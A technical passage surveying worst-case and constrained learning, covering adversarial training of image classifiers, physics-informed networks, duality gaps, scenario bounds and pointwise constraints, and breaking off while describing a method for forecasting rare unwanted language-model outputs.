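The amount of noise matters because a sampler that drew shifts exactly in proportion to the loss would be nearly useless here. In the earlier example, an image has 3,072 numbers, each free to change by 0.03, and the loss has a slope of size 0.05 in each. If the loss on the unaltered image is 0.5, uniformly random shifts change it by about 0.05. Sampling in proportion to the loss favours high-loss shifts so slightly that the expected loss is only 0.505, while moving every number by 0.03 in the direction that increases the loss raises it to 5.1. Almost all shifts are harmless, and weighting them by the loss doesn't favour the harmful ones enough to offset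 this.

If we sampled shifts exactly from the density ℓ/∫ℓ, the average gradient with respect to θ would be ∫ℓ∇ℓ/∫ℓ, which is the gradient of ½∫ℓ² divided by a positive number. So for each example, training would reduce the mean of the squared loss over random shifts, which is much closer to the average loss than to the maximum loss.

Robey and colleagues used very little noise, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10, because more noise made the networks less robust. In the example, the logarithm of the loss has a slope of 0.1 in every pixel, so noise of that size would practically never flip a sign, and the algorithm would climb as gradient ascent does. Its results are evidence about a slightly randomised search and provide little evidence about sampling from the density in the theory.

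### A limit on the clean loss

The algorithm's second component addresses the loss of accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. Robey and colleagues minimise the adversarial risk R subject to a limit ρ on the average clean loss A. The Lagrangian is R(θ) + ν(A(θ) − ρ), with a single multiplier ν ≥ 0. After each round of training they add a small multiple of A − ρ to ν, and reset ν to zero if it becomes negative. The weight on clean images therefore grows while the clean loss is above the limit and shrinks once it is below.

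With the four targets 0, 0, 0 and 10, the problem is to minimise the worst-case loss W while keeping the average loss A at or below 21. The multiplier ν starts at 0 and rises in each round by half the amount by which A exceeds 21. The minimiser of W is θ = 5, where A is 25, so ν rises to 2. The minimiser of W + 2A is still 5, so ν rises to 4. The minimiser of W + 4A is θ = 4, where A is exactly 21, and ν stops changing. The earlier problem of minimising the average with no loss above 36 had the same solution, with a multiplier of 0.25 on the loss for the target 10. The objective and the limit are swapped here, so the multiplier is the reciprocal, 4.

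Robey and colleagues compared their algorithm on CIFAR-10 with several others, including TRADES, which penalises changes in the prediction under attack. They used a ResNet-18 network and pixel shifts of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and measured accuracy against a one-step attack and against 20 steps of projected gradient ascent.

| Training | Clean | One step | Twenty steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
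| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 55.2% | 49.6% |
| Sampler, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 54.4% | 48.4% |
| Sampler, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 55.4% | 50.1% |
| Sampler, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Sampler, fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 55.3% | 49.5% |
| Sampler, fixed ν = 1 | 84.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |

At ρ = 0.8, the sampler beats standard adversarial training by 1.2 points on clean images and 2 points under the stronger attack. A longer sweep in the same paper lists this network at only 83.8% clean accuracy, with the same figures under attack. But the sweep also includes a network at ρ = 0.7 with 85.3% clean and 50.3% robust accuracy, so the result of 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy doesn't depend on the doubtful ρ = 0.8 entry. Training took about 50% longer than standard adversarial training.

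The last two rows are an ablation with ν fixed. Robey and colleagues conclude from it that their results depend on adapting the multiplier during training, but the table only partly supports this. The network with ν fixed at 0.1 is better on all three measures than the adaptive one at ρ = 0.5. Adapting the multiplier does reach higher accuracy under the 20-step attack, but at a lower clean accuracy, and nobody ran fixed weights below 0.1, which might have had the same effect. Oddly, clean accuracy was lower at ν = 1 than at ν = 0.1, although a larger ν puts more weight on clean images. The better argument for the constraint is the practical one that a limit on the loss, unlike a penalty weight, has the same meaning for any data set.

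On CIFAR-10, the sampler also used a different loss from standard adversarial training, one that compares the network's predictions before and after the shift, as TRADES does. So the table can't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the loss.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) reran the comparison and got 84.8% clean and 50.0% robust accuracy for the sampler, against 84.4% and 47.1% for standard adversarial training. The attack was again projected gradient ascent. None of these robust accuracies was measured with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, so they are upper bounds on the true values, and a lead of two or three points could shrink or vanish under such an attack.

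### Ignoring the rarest shifts

That 2022 paper mainly presents a method that draws shifts at random. It replaces the largest loss around each example with a tail average, the mean loss over the worst fraction q of shifts in the box. In each training step, the algorithm draws shifts uniformly, adjusts the example's threshold until about a fraction q of the losses exceeds it, and takes a gradient step on the excess. The search for the threshold is convex for any network, so the method avoids the hard inner maximisation.

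The resulting network classified 93.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost as many as a network trained on the average loss (94.4%), but its accuracy under projected gradient ascent was 0.7%. It did best on the measure the method was designed for, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random shifts. The tail average reached 88.6% on this measure, compared with 82.9% for the sampler of Robey and colleagues and 79.2% for average-loss training.

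The paper's result on linear classifiers explains how one network can do well on random shifts and badly under attack. Suppose the shifts fill a ball of radius ε in d dimensions and each class has a Gaussian distribution. Ignoring the worst fraction q of shifts is then the same as facing an attacker with a smaller radius, equal to the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap that contains a fraction q of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions with q = 1%, that radius is about 0.04ε. As d grows, the loss of accuracy compared with the best ordinary classifier shrinks to zero for any fixed positive q, but not for q = 0.

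Whether this is a good trade depends on where the shifts come from, because an attacker will seek out the worst 1%, while camera noise produces those cases only by chance.

### Why differential equations need more than an average

Sampling suits differential equations better, because the domain often has only two or three dimensions. A differential equation relates a function u to its rates of change. A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t and estimates u(x, t). (Until the end of the section on differential equations, t is time and α is a threshold.) The training program differentiates the network to compute the residual r, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation at a given point. The usual loss is the average of r² over randomly chosen points, plus a weighted penalty for errors in matching the known values at the boundary and the starting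 time.

Moro and Chamon argue that this is the wrong problem. The weak form of an equation requires the integral of the residual against every test function in a large class to be zero, but the residual need not be zero at every point. They prove that u is a weak solution if the expected squared residual is zero under every square-integrable density on the domain, and conclude that training has to cover all such densities, not just the uniform one.

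This makes no difference if the loss reaches exactly zero, though. If the uniform average of r² is zero, r is zero at almost every point, so the average of r² under any other density is also zero. The worst case matters only because training stops short of zero. Suppose r is 1 on a ten-thousandth of a domain of volume 1 and zero elsewhere. The average of r² is then only 0.0001, but a test function with a total weight of 1, all of it on that small region, gives an integral of 1. If r² is at most ε everywhere, no test function with a total weight of 1 can give an integral above √ε.

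Whether such a small region spoils the solution depends on the equation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, answered this for a class of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations. The solution gives the lowest expected cost of steering a random process from each state and time, and its gradient determines the best way to steer. Let n be the number of dimensions of the state, and measure the residual by the integral of |r|^p. They proved that for p up to n/4, the class contains an equation for which some functions satisfy the condition at the final time exactly and have an arbitrarily small residual, yet are arbitrarily far from the solution. With the usual p = 2, this happens in eight or more dimensions. When p is large enough, of the order of n, a small residual guarantees a good approximation to the solution,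 and a small maximum of |r| guarantees one in any dimension.

In high dimensions, a large error can have almost no effect on the average loss. In 100 dimensions, a ball half as wide as the domain takes up about 10⁻³⁰ of the domain's volume. A residual of a million throughout that ball would add about 10⁻¹⁸ to the average of r².

### Searching for the largest residual

Wang and colleagues use adversarial training to minimise the largest residual. They draw random points, move each by 20 steps of gradient ascent on the squared residual, then take a training step on the average squared residual at the moved points. They treat points at the final time the same way. On a 100-dimensional control problem with a known solution, the average error relative to the size of the solution was as follows.

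| Training objective | Relative error |
| --- | --- |
| Average of r² | 3.47% |
| Average of r⁴ | 2.42% |
| Average of r⁸ | 53.55% |
| Average of r¹⁶ | 113.24% |
| r² at points moved by gradient ascent | 0.27% |

In 250 dimensions, gradient ascent reduced the error from 6.74% to 0.95%. Errors that also include the gradient fell by a factor of four to five in both cases, which matters because the gradient determines the control.

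By the theorem, a network with a small r¹⁶ loss would be accurate, but training may fail to find one, so the failure at high powers does not contradict the theorem. In an average of sixteenth powers, a residual twice as large as another counts 65,536 times as much. One or two points then dominate the loss on a batch of 100, and the training steps become very erratic.

A harder search was not always better either. The search worked best when the number of steps times the step size was 1. With 20 steps of size 0.2 instead of 0.05, the error was 8.8%, higher than with the ordinary average loss. The search also has to cover both parts of the problem. When only the points at the final time moved, the error was 2.79%.

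### Sampling the residual

Moro and Chamon keep the worst case but change how they approach it. They also object to the fixed weight between the residual and the boundary term, which Wang and colleagues retain. Their problem is

minimise the worst-case boundary error, subject to a worst-case squared residual of at most ε.

A multiplier λ on the constraint rises and falls during training, as ν does in the method for images. The method replaces each worst-case loss with an expected loss under a density proportional to [ℓ − α]₊, where ℓ is the squared error at a point. A high α would bring this expected loss close to the supremum, but the algorithm again sets α to zero.

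To draw the points, they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. From the current point, propose a random move to another point.
2. If the squared residual is higher there, move. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old, so a point with half the squared residual has an even chance.
3. Repeat. Discard the first 4,000 steps and keep the next 1,000 points for training.

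The ratio does not depend on the normalising constant. Unlike Langevin sampling or gradient ascent, the method does not need the gradient of the residual, only its value, so it avoids differentiating the equation once more.

In few dimensions, sampling in proportion to the loss makes a real difference to which points the network sees. Suppose the squared residual is 1 on a ten-thousandth of the domain and 0.01 elsewhere. Of 1,000 points, we expect 0.1 in the bad region if we sample uniformly and about 10 if we sample in proportion to the squared residual. The expected loss is still only 0.02, far below the worst case of 1. By the calculation for images, exact sampling with threshold zero minimises the mean of ℓ², which here is the mean of r⁴. In the 100-dimensional problem of Wang and colleagues, that objective was only a modest improvement on r². Moro and Chamon work with equations in fewer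 dimensions, where large errors are easier to find by sampling.

They compared the method with an ordinary physics-informed network and with R3, a method that keeps sampling points where the residual is high. The convection equation describes a quantity carried along at speed β, and the reaction–diffusion equation describes one that spreads and grows. The eikonal equation fixes the steepness of u and is used to compute distances. All figures are relative errors, averaged over ten runs.

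| Equation | Average of r² | R3 | Constrained sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convection, β = 30 | 1.17% | 1.00% | 0.97% |
| Convection, β = 50 | 56.5% | 29.0% | 3.74% |
| Reaction–diffusion, slower reaction | 0.75% | 0.74% | 1.82% |
| Reaction–diffusion, faster reaction | 79.6% | 0.67% | 0.76% |
| Eikonal | 87.1% | 85.5% | 9.95% |

The new method greatly improves on minimizing the average loss in problems where that approach fails, though R3 is slightly better on the faster reaction. It gives no improvement where minimizing the average already works, and in one such case its error is more than twice as large. It also took about five times as much computation. These runs used fixed boundary points because sampling them made little difference.

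The extra computation is worthwhile when one network has to solve a whole family of equations. Moro and Chamon trained a network on convection at all speeds β from 1 to 30, treating β as one more coordinate to sample. Training on the average loss over a grid of speeds matched this network's accuracy only with 30 speeds in the grid, which took six times as many evaluations of the equation per pass. During training, the sampled points moved first to early times and later to high speeds without a preset schedule, whereas other researchers had designed schedules by hand to train on early times first.

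They also compare this approach with the finite element method, the standard numerical technique. For a family of two-dimensional Helmholtz equations, which describe waves, training took 31.1 hours. A finite element solver of similar accuracy needed 4.3 minutes per equation, so it is far faster for a single equation but could have solved fewer than 440 in the time training took. Once trained, the network solved 10,000 in 4 minutes.

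The same framework can limit the error on each known solution in a set, instead of using the usual average. This lowered test errors by 6% to 23% on five problems, and the multipliers showed which starting conditions the network found hard to fit. For one equation, these were the very small and very large ones.

### Duality without convexity

Both algorithms adjust a multiplier while they train θ. This is sound if the dual problem has the same value as the original, but there is no obvious reason why it should for a neural network. The two values can differ even when there are only two models to choose from. The first has a robust loss of 1 and a clean loss of 3, the second has a robust loss of 3 and a clean loss of 1, and the clean loss can be at most 2. Only the second model meets this limit, so the original problem has value 3. The Lagrangian is 1 + ν for the first model and 3 − ν for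 the second. The smaller of these is largest at ν = 1, where both equal 2, so the dual problem has value 2 and the duality gap is 1.

A half-and-half mixture of the two models would have both losses equal to 2, which would close the gap. The argument for neural networks is that a large network can approximate such mixtures. A network's loss is not convex in θ, but the usual losses are convex in the prediction, so averaging two networks' predictions gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. The same holds for the adversarial risk, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. If we could choose any function in the convex hull of the networks, meaning any weighted average of their predictions, the problem would be convex and have no gap.

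Suppose that for every function in the hull, some network's predictions are within a distance a of that function's, and that the loss changes by at most M per unit change in the prediction. Let P be the best value over networks when the clean loss is at most ρ, and let D be the value of the dual problem. Let P′ be the best value over the hull when the limit is tightened to ρ − Ma, and let ν′ be the multiplier for that problem.

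- Some network is within a of the solution. Its objective is at most P′ + Ma and its clean loss at most ρ, so it is allowed, and P ≤ P′ + Ma.
- The hull contains every network. At the multiplier ν′, the lowest value of the Lagrangian over networks is therefore at least its lowest value over the hull, which is P′ − ν′Ma. So D ≥ P′ − ν′Ma.

Subtracting gives P − D ≤ (1 + ν′)Ma. The gap shrinks as the networks get better at approximating mixtures, and grows with the multiplier, which is large when the limit is hard to meet. (Robey and colleagues state the approximation part of their bound without the factor for the multiplier, but the second step produces it.)

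Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, proved a bound of this form for limits on average losses, with a further term for the error from using a finite sample. Richer networks reduce the approximation error but need more data to keep the sampling error small. Chamon and colleagues also point out that the dual problem on a sample is close to the true problem, while no such guarantee exists for solving the constrained problem on the sample directly.

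For average losses, the network only has to be close to the mixture on average, but a worst-case loss needs it to be close at every point, so Robey and colleagues assume that it is. For differential equations, the derivatives must also be close, because the residual depends on them.

With nonlinear equations, the argument fails earlier. The eikonal equation requires the gradient of u to have length 1. If u solves it, so does −u, but their average is zero, which does not satisfy the equation at any point. The set of solutions is therefore not convex, even among all functions, so a larger network does not close the gap. Moro and Chamon's constrained method did very well on this equation compared with the baselines, but duality theory does not explain why.

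### Recovering a model from the multipliers

Even with no duality gap, the right multiplier doesn't guarantee a good θ. In the two-model example, the first model minimises the Lagrangian for ν below 1 and the second for ν above 1. An algorithm that adjusts ν step by step will hover around ν = 1 and keep switching between the first model, which breaks the limit, and the second, which is needlessly conservative.

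Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed the same behaviour in practice. They trained a network to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with limits on how much the prediction could change when the recorded race or gender changed. After the accuracy settled, the network broke at least one limit in 85% of the iterations shown, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would probably give a model that violates a limit. The usual theoretical remedy is to store all the models from training and pick one at random for each prediction. That takes a lot of memory and is hard to defend to a person whose result depended on the draw.

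Their theorem gives conditions under which this is unnecessary. It bounds the difference in constraint values between a network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers and the best function in a convex class. The bound is a constant times √a, where a is again the approximation error. The constant is larger when the multipliers are larger or the constraints are closer to duplicating one another. In the experiment, the last network from training was about as accurate and as fair as a random choice among the stored ones, and the constraint violations shrank by up to a factor of ten as the network's capacity increased.

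A larger model thus makes the constrained problem easier to solve as well as easier to fit, which is encouraging for deep learning. But the theorem assumes that the objective is strongly convex in the predictions, and a worst-case loss is not. A small change to a prediction where the loss is below its maximum leaves the worst-case loss unchanged, so many functions can share the same optimal value. Elenter and colleagues also assume average losses throughout. Moro and Chamon rely on this theory after rewriting each worst case as an expected loss, but the density in that expectation depends on θ and so changes as the network trains, which means the result does not carry over directly.

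### A first-order method with a convergence rate

A different line of work drops the dual problem and proves convergence for the parameters themselves. Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, minimise a worst-case objective f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0, where g is itself a maximum over infinitely many constraints. Each iteration has two parts:

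1. Run some steps of gradient ascent for the adversary in the objective and for the one in the constraint, starting from their previous positions.
2. Move θ in the direction d = −∇f − λ∇g, with λ = [α‖∇g‖ − ∇f·∇g]₊/‖∇g‖².

Among all directions that reduce g at a rate of at least α‖∇g‖, this d is the closest to steepest descent on f. If steepest descent on f already reduces g fast enough, λ is zero. The method also sets λ to zero when the constraint holds.

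In the four-target example, f is the average loss and the worst loss is limited to 36. At θ = 2.5, the slope of f is zero and the slope of g is −15, so λ = α/15 and θ increases at rate α. Just below θ = 4, the slopes of f and g are 3 and −12, so λ = 0.25 + α/12. As α shrinks during the run, λ approaches 0.25, the multiplier from the original calculation.

Under their assumptions, Melcher and colleagues prove that the method finds a point where the combined gradient ∇f + λ∇g, the constraint violation, and the product λg are all below ε in size after about ε⁻³ iterations, or a million for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. This rate applies when the gradient of the constraint stays above some fixed size wherever θ violates it, which keeps θ from getting stuck outside the allowed region where the gradient is nearly zero. Under weaker versions of this condition, the violation and the product can take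 longer to shrink. They describe these as the first such bounds for non-convex problems with infinitely many constraints. As usual for non-convex problems, the guarantee is for a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

The stricter assumption is that each adversary's problem is strongly concave, or satisfies a similar condition under which gradient ascent always finds the maximum. A network's loss as a function of a shift in its input image has neither property, so the guarantee does not cover adversarial training on pixels. It does cover an adversary that puts weights on a fixed list of examples and incurs a quadratic penalty for uneven weights. These weights are the norm-limited density ψ on a finite domain, and each way of distributing them gives one of the infinitely many constraints. The functions must also be smooth, which rules out ReLU units.

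Their experiments fit this case. They split the labels of a data set into two tasks and trained a network with one hidden layer to minimise the worst reweighted loss on one task while limiting the worst reweighted loss on the other. On two data sets, one of overlapping handwritten digits and one of heart patients, the method steadily reduced the violation of that limit. An exchange method, which adds the most violated constraint in each round, did not. Adding the second task to the objective with a fixed weight also worked poorly, because small weights left the limit violated and large ones made training unstable.

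## Learning a worst case from a finite sample (2021 to 2026)

Suppose a model fails only in a region of inputs that has probability 1/10,000. A random sample of 1,000 points misses the region about 90% of the time, since 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905. A sample needs about 30,000 points to have a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once. A service that answers a billion queries would reach it about 100,000 times.

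A random sample estimates the average loss far better than the worst-case loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the mean over 1,000 random points has a standard error of at most 0.016 for any data distribution. The largest loss in the same sample never exceeds the worst-case loss, but it can be lower by any amount. To say more, we need either some knowledge of the loss between the sampled points or a guarantee that allows exceptions.

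### A bump between the samples

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, studied how many samples an algorithm needs to recover an unknown function to within ε everywhere on the d-dimensional unit cube. If all we know is that neural networks approximate the function well, any algorithm needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, even if it can pick the sample points at random. Halving ε multiplies this lower bound by 2^d, or about 1,000 in ten dimensions.

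A thin bump explains why. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, use one in their proof:

1. Cut the cube into more than m equal cells. At least one cell contains no sample.
2. Take a function that rises to a peak inside that cell and is zero everywhere else. Its value at every sample is zero.
3. The algorithm cannot tell this function from one that is zero everywhere, so it returns the same answer for both. For at least one of them, the answer is wrong somewhere by half the height of the peak.

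The peak's maximum height depends on how steep the function may be. Suppose the function can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, measured as the largest change in any coordinate. With 25 cells along each side of the cube, the peak is 0.02 high and the error is at least 0.01. Ruling out a hidden bump takes one sample per cell, which is 625 samples in two dimensions and about 10^14 in ten. Choosing each point based on earlier values doesn't help, because every value is zero until a sample hits the bump. Choosing points at random doesn't help much either. With m samples and 2m cells, at least half the cells contain no sample, so a bump placed in a random cell is missed at least half the time.

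ReLU networks can produce such bumps easily. For each coordinate, three units make a triangle of height 1 and half-width 1/M:

T(x) = [1 + Mx]₊ − 2[Mx]₊ + [Mx − 1]₊.

Adding the d triangles, subtracting d − 1 and applying one more ReLU unit gives a function that is positive only where all the triangles are positive, and three layers are enough to compute it.

Berner and colleagues calculated how many samples it takes to learn any network of a given size to an accuracy of 1/1024 everywhere. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights between −2 and 2, the number is at least about 10^160, even though these networks have only about 11,000 parameters.

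That number is so large mostly because weights of 2 in layers of 45 units compound from layer to layer, which allows the network to be very steep. If instead the squares of all the weights in a layer must sum to at most 4, the same theorem gives about 7 × 10^15 samples. That is still impractical, and at an accuracy of 0.02 the bound drops below one sample and is uninformative. The theorem concerns the network in the class that is hardest to learn, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical ones are as hard.

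Their experiments suggest a milder version of the problem. They trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable, and its largest error was 0.19, about 70 times its average error of 0.0028. When they trained networks to imitate other networks with random weights, the largest errors again came from spikes that the samples had missed.

Some kinds of prior knowledge about a function reduce the number of samples needed for a small worst-case error. A polynomial of degree below m in one variable is determined by its values at m points, so it cannot have an undetected bump between them. For functions with s derivatives, classical methods reach an error of about m^(−s/d), which falls faster for smoother functions. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that if we know only that networks approximate a function well, the error falls no faster than about m^(−1/d), however good the approximation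 is. If we know that a polynomial approximates the target, we can fit the polynomial first and then write it as a network, though Berner and colleagues point out that this is very different from how people use deep learning. The root-mean-square error is easier to reduce than the worst-case error. It can fall almost as fast as m^(−1/2) in any dimension, because a thin bump barely affects it.

### A guarantee with exceptions

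Without such knowledge, a sample can still give a bound that holds with high probability. Suppose we test a trained model on N fresh random points, and let t be the largest loss among them. If more than a fraction ε of all data points had a loss above t, the chance of drawing none of those points would be at most (1 − ε)^N. With N = 2,995, we can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of data points have a loss above t. This works for any model, including a neural network, because the test points are not used to choose θ.

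Training chooses θ to fit the sample, so the same points then give weaker evidence. The scenario approach handles this for convex problems. It draws N data points, called scenarios, and solves the threshold problem with constraints only at those points.

The violation probability is the chance that a new point has a loss above the resulting t. It can be bounded by considering the same problem solved on N + 1 points. If θ has p components, the loss is convex in θ, and the solution is unique, at most p + 1 of the points change the solution when removed. A new point can violate the solution for the other N only if removing it changes the solution for all N + 1. Each of the N + 1 points is equally likely to be the last one drawn, so the average violation probability is at most (p + 1)/(N + 1).

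For example, if the model is a single number θ and the loss is the absolute error |θ − y|, the solution is the midpoint between the smallest and largest targets in the sample. A new target violates this solution if it falls outside the sample's range, which happens with probability exactly 2/(N + 1) for continuous targets.

In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved a sharper result. The probability that the sample gives a solution with a violation probability above ε is at most

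Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to p,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from N. To keep this below β, it is enough that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + p + 1).

For a linear model with 20 parameters, ε = 1% and β = one in a million, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 21), or about 7,000 points. Making β a million times smaller adds only about 2,800. Halving ε doubles the number, and no finite sample achieves ε = 0. With a million parameters, the formula requires 200 million points. It doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in θ. The bound also doesn't limit the loss at the exceptions.

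### Exceptions among the shifts

The adversarial risk can allow exceptions too. In its threshold form, the threshold t for each example must bound the loss under every allowed shift δ. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* requires this only for a share 1 − ρ of the shifts:

minimise t, subject to P(ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ρ, with δ drawn at random.

The smallest such t is the value-at-risk of the loss, which at ρ = 0 is the essential supremum. The paper's algorithm minimises the tail average, which is the tightest convex upper bound on the value-at-risk.

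We can draw as many random shifts of an image as we like. If a classifier makes no mistake on 299 of them, we can be 95% confident that it classifies at least 99% of all shifts correctly. On this 99% test, the method's lead over the best alternative was smaller on photographs of house numbers (1.82 points) and handwritten digits (0.20 points) than on CIFAR-10.

Letting the learner ignore some shifts can also reduce the number of training examples it needs. For any share ρ₀ below one half, the paper constructs a class of classifiers that requires on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples to learn if every shift counts, but only a fixed number if the learner may ignore a share ρ₀ of them. The saving is modest here, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million. For some other classes, earlier researchers had shown that no finite number of examples is enough for full robustness.

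### Requirements at almost every point

Boero and colleagues study the limit in which the permitted share of exceptions is zero. Their problem combines an average with a pointwise constraint:

minimise E[ℓ₀(θ; z)], subject to ℓ(θ; z) ≤ c at almost every z.

The losses ℓ₀ and ℓ can differ. In fine-tuning a language model, for example, ℓ₀ can measure how far the model's answers to old prompts drift from the original model's, while the constraint requires the model to assign at least a fixed probability to the correct answer for every new prompt.

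We can impose the limit only at the N sampled points. A good solution should still meet the limit at nearly all new points, and its average loss should be close to the true optimum. The first property holds if, for every model in the class, the share of points that meet the limit is nearly the same in the sample as in the population. With finite data, a limit meant to hold at almost every point is therefore guaranteed only with some exceptions.

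The second part can fail even then. The sample has fewer constraints than the full problem, so its optimum tends to be too low. In a one-dimensional example, each data point is a number x between 0 and 1, and the task is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x at almost every x. If x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the solution is θ = 0 and the optimal value is 1. On a sample, θ only has to be at most the smallest value drawn, x₁, so the solution is θ = x₁ and the optimal value is (1 − x₁)², which is too low by about 2x₁.

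The size of x₁ depends on how often small values occur. If x is uniform, x₁ is about 1/N. If small values are rarer, with P(x ≤ a) = exp(1 − 1/a), x₁ is about 1/(1 + ln N).

| Sample size N | Error, uniform x | Error, rare small values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.13 |

In the second case, a thousand times as many samples reduce the error by less than half. The error falls even more slowly for some other distributions, so no rate holds for all distributions. But by the scenario argument, a new x violates the sample's solution with probability 1/(N + 1) in both cases. A small violation probability therefore doesn't show that the optimal value is accurate.

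### The multiplier as a ratio of densities

The multipliers explain the difference. The Lagrangian adds the term E[λ(z)(ℓ(θ; z) − c)] to the objective, where λ(z) ≥ 0 is the multiplier at z. Write p(z) for the data density and ψ(z) for λ(z)p(z). The added term is then the integral of ψ(z)(ℓ(θ; z) − c), so ψ plays the part of the worst-case density and

λ(z) = ψ(z)/p(z).

λ is large at points that strongly affect the optimum but rarely appear in a sample, as in the four-target example. In the one-dimensional example, ψ puts a mass of 2 on the single point x = 0, since (θ − 1)² + 2θ is smallest at θ = 0. The total mass of ψ need not be one when the limit is fixed. The point x = 0 has probability zero, so λ is unbounded.

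The main theorem of Boero and colleagues concerns the case in which λ is at most some number γ at almost every point. Let ζ be a standard bound on the difference between the sample mean and the true mean of ℓ that holds for every model in the class at once, and let ζ₀ be the same for ℓ₀. With high probability, the optimal values of the true dual problem and the sample's dual problem then differ by at most

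2ζ₀ + γζ.

The proof bounds the sample's dual value from below and then from above. The lower bound uses the true optimal λ, evaluated at the sampled points, as the sample's multipliers. These weights are at most γ, so they increase the sampling error of ℓ by at most a factor of γ. The sample's Lagrangian is therefore within ζ₀ + γζ of the true one for every θ, and their minima differ by at most the same amount. The sample's best multipliers can only raise the sample's minimum, so its dual value is at most ζ₀ + γζ below the true one. The upper bound spreads each of the sample's best multipliers over a tiny ball around its point. This gives a multiplier for the true problem with almost the same constraint term, so the sample's dual value is at most about ζ₀ above the true one.

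If ζ falls as 1/√N, raising γ from 1 to 10 requires 100 times as many samples to keep the second term equally small. A bounded λ is sufficient but not necessary. With uniform x, the example above has an unbounded λ, but its error still falls as 1/N.

For convex problems, the guarantee carries over from the dual to the original problem, but for neural networks it includes an extra term for the duality gap. If we train through the multipliers, the guarantee holds for at least one θ that minimises the Lagrangian, but training may find a different one.

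### Clipping the multipliers

When λ is too large, we can simply cap it at γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this amounts to letting every point exceed its limit at a price:

minimise E[ℓ₀(θ; z)] + γE|u(z)|, subject to ℓ(θ; z) ≤ c + u(z) at almost every z.

The proof is similar to the one for the tail average, except that the limit c is fixed, whereas the tail average's threshold t is a variable. Wherever λ(z) exceeds the slack penalty γ, increasing the slack u(z) without bound sends the Lagrangian to −∞, so λ must be at most γ almost everywhere. The result is the original dual problem with this upper bound on λ.

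Clipping adds one operation after each update of the multipliers during training and does not require computing u. The learning guarantee then holds without any assumption about λ, but it applies to the relaxed problem. A larger γ keeps this problem closer to the original but makes it harder to learn. In the example with uniform x, the relaxed problem is to minimise (θ − 1)² + γθ²/2, and its solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). At γ = 18, θ is 0.1, which breaks the limit for a tenth of all x, and the optimal value is 0.9 instead of 1. At γ = 198, θ is 0.01 and the optimal value is 0.99, but the term γζ is eleven times as large.

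Boero and colleagues fit a polynomial to noisy samples of a sine wave. When the polynomial has to stay within a fixed distance of every sample, it bends to follow the noise. Capping the multipliers lets it exceed that distance at a few samples, and the curve becomes smoother and closer to the sine wave.

### Predicting whether a team of agents will succeed

Their main experiment uses a classifier that predicts whether a group of cooperating language-model agents will solve a programming task. Its input is the task and a graph showing each agent's instructions and which agents pass work to which. The tasks come from MBPP and HumanEval, and HumanEval supplies far fewer of the training examples. Training minimises the classifier's average loss while keeping the loss on each example below a fixed limit.

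The multipliers were larger for HumanEval, as expected from the density ratio for underrepresented data. With the multipliers capped at γ = 1, the test results changed as follows relative to average-loss training.

| Source | Loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (minority) | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP (majority) | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The large rise in MBPP loss hardly affected accuracy, because most of it came from examples that the classifier still got right, but with less confidence. Boero and colleagues therefore consider it a minor drawback. It matters more to anyone who uses the predicted probabilities, for example to decide which workflow to pay for.

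Without the cap, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 here means the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of 22%, so the cap mainly prevents confident mistakes. A classifier that always answers "50%" is useless but has a loss of only 0.69 on every example, which is a good reason to keep the average loss as the objective. The experiment covers one data set and compares the method only with average-loss training. With two known sources, balanced sampling or the worst-group objective might have done as well.

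### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Developers of language models test on thousands of queries and then answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to extrapolate from one to the other. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted output. This is informative even if no test produces a failure, since a query with p = 10⁻⁴ is much closer to causing one than a query with p = 10⁻⁹. The forecast takes four steps:

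1. Compute p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

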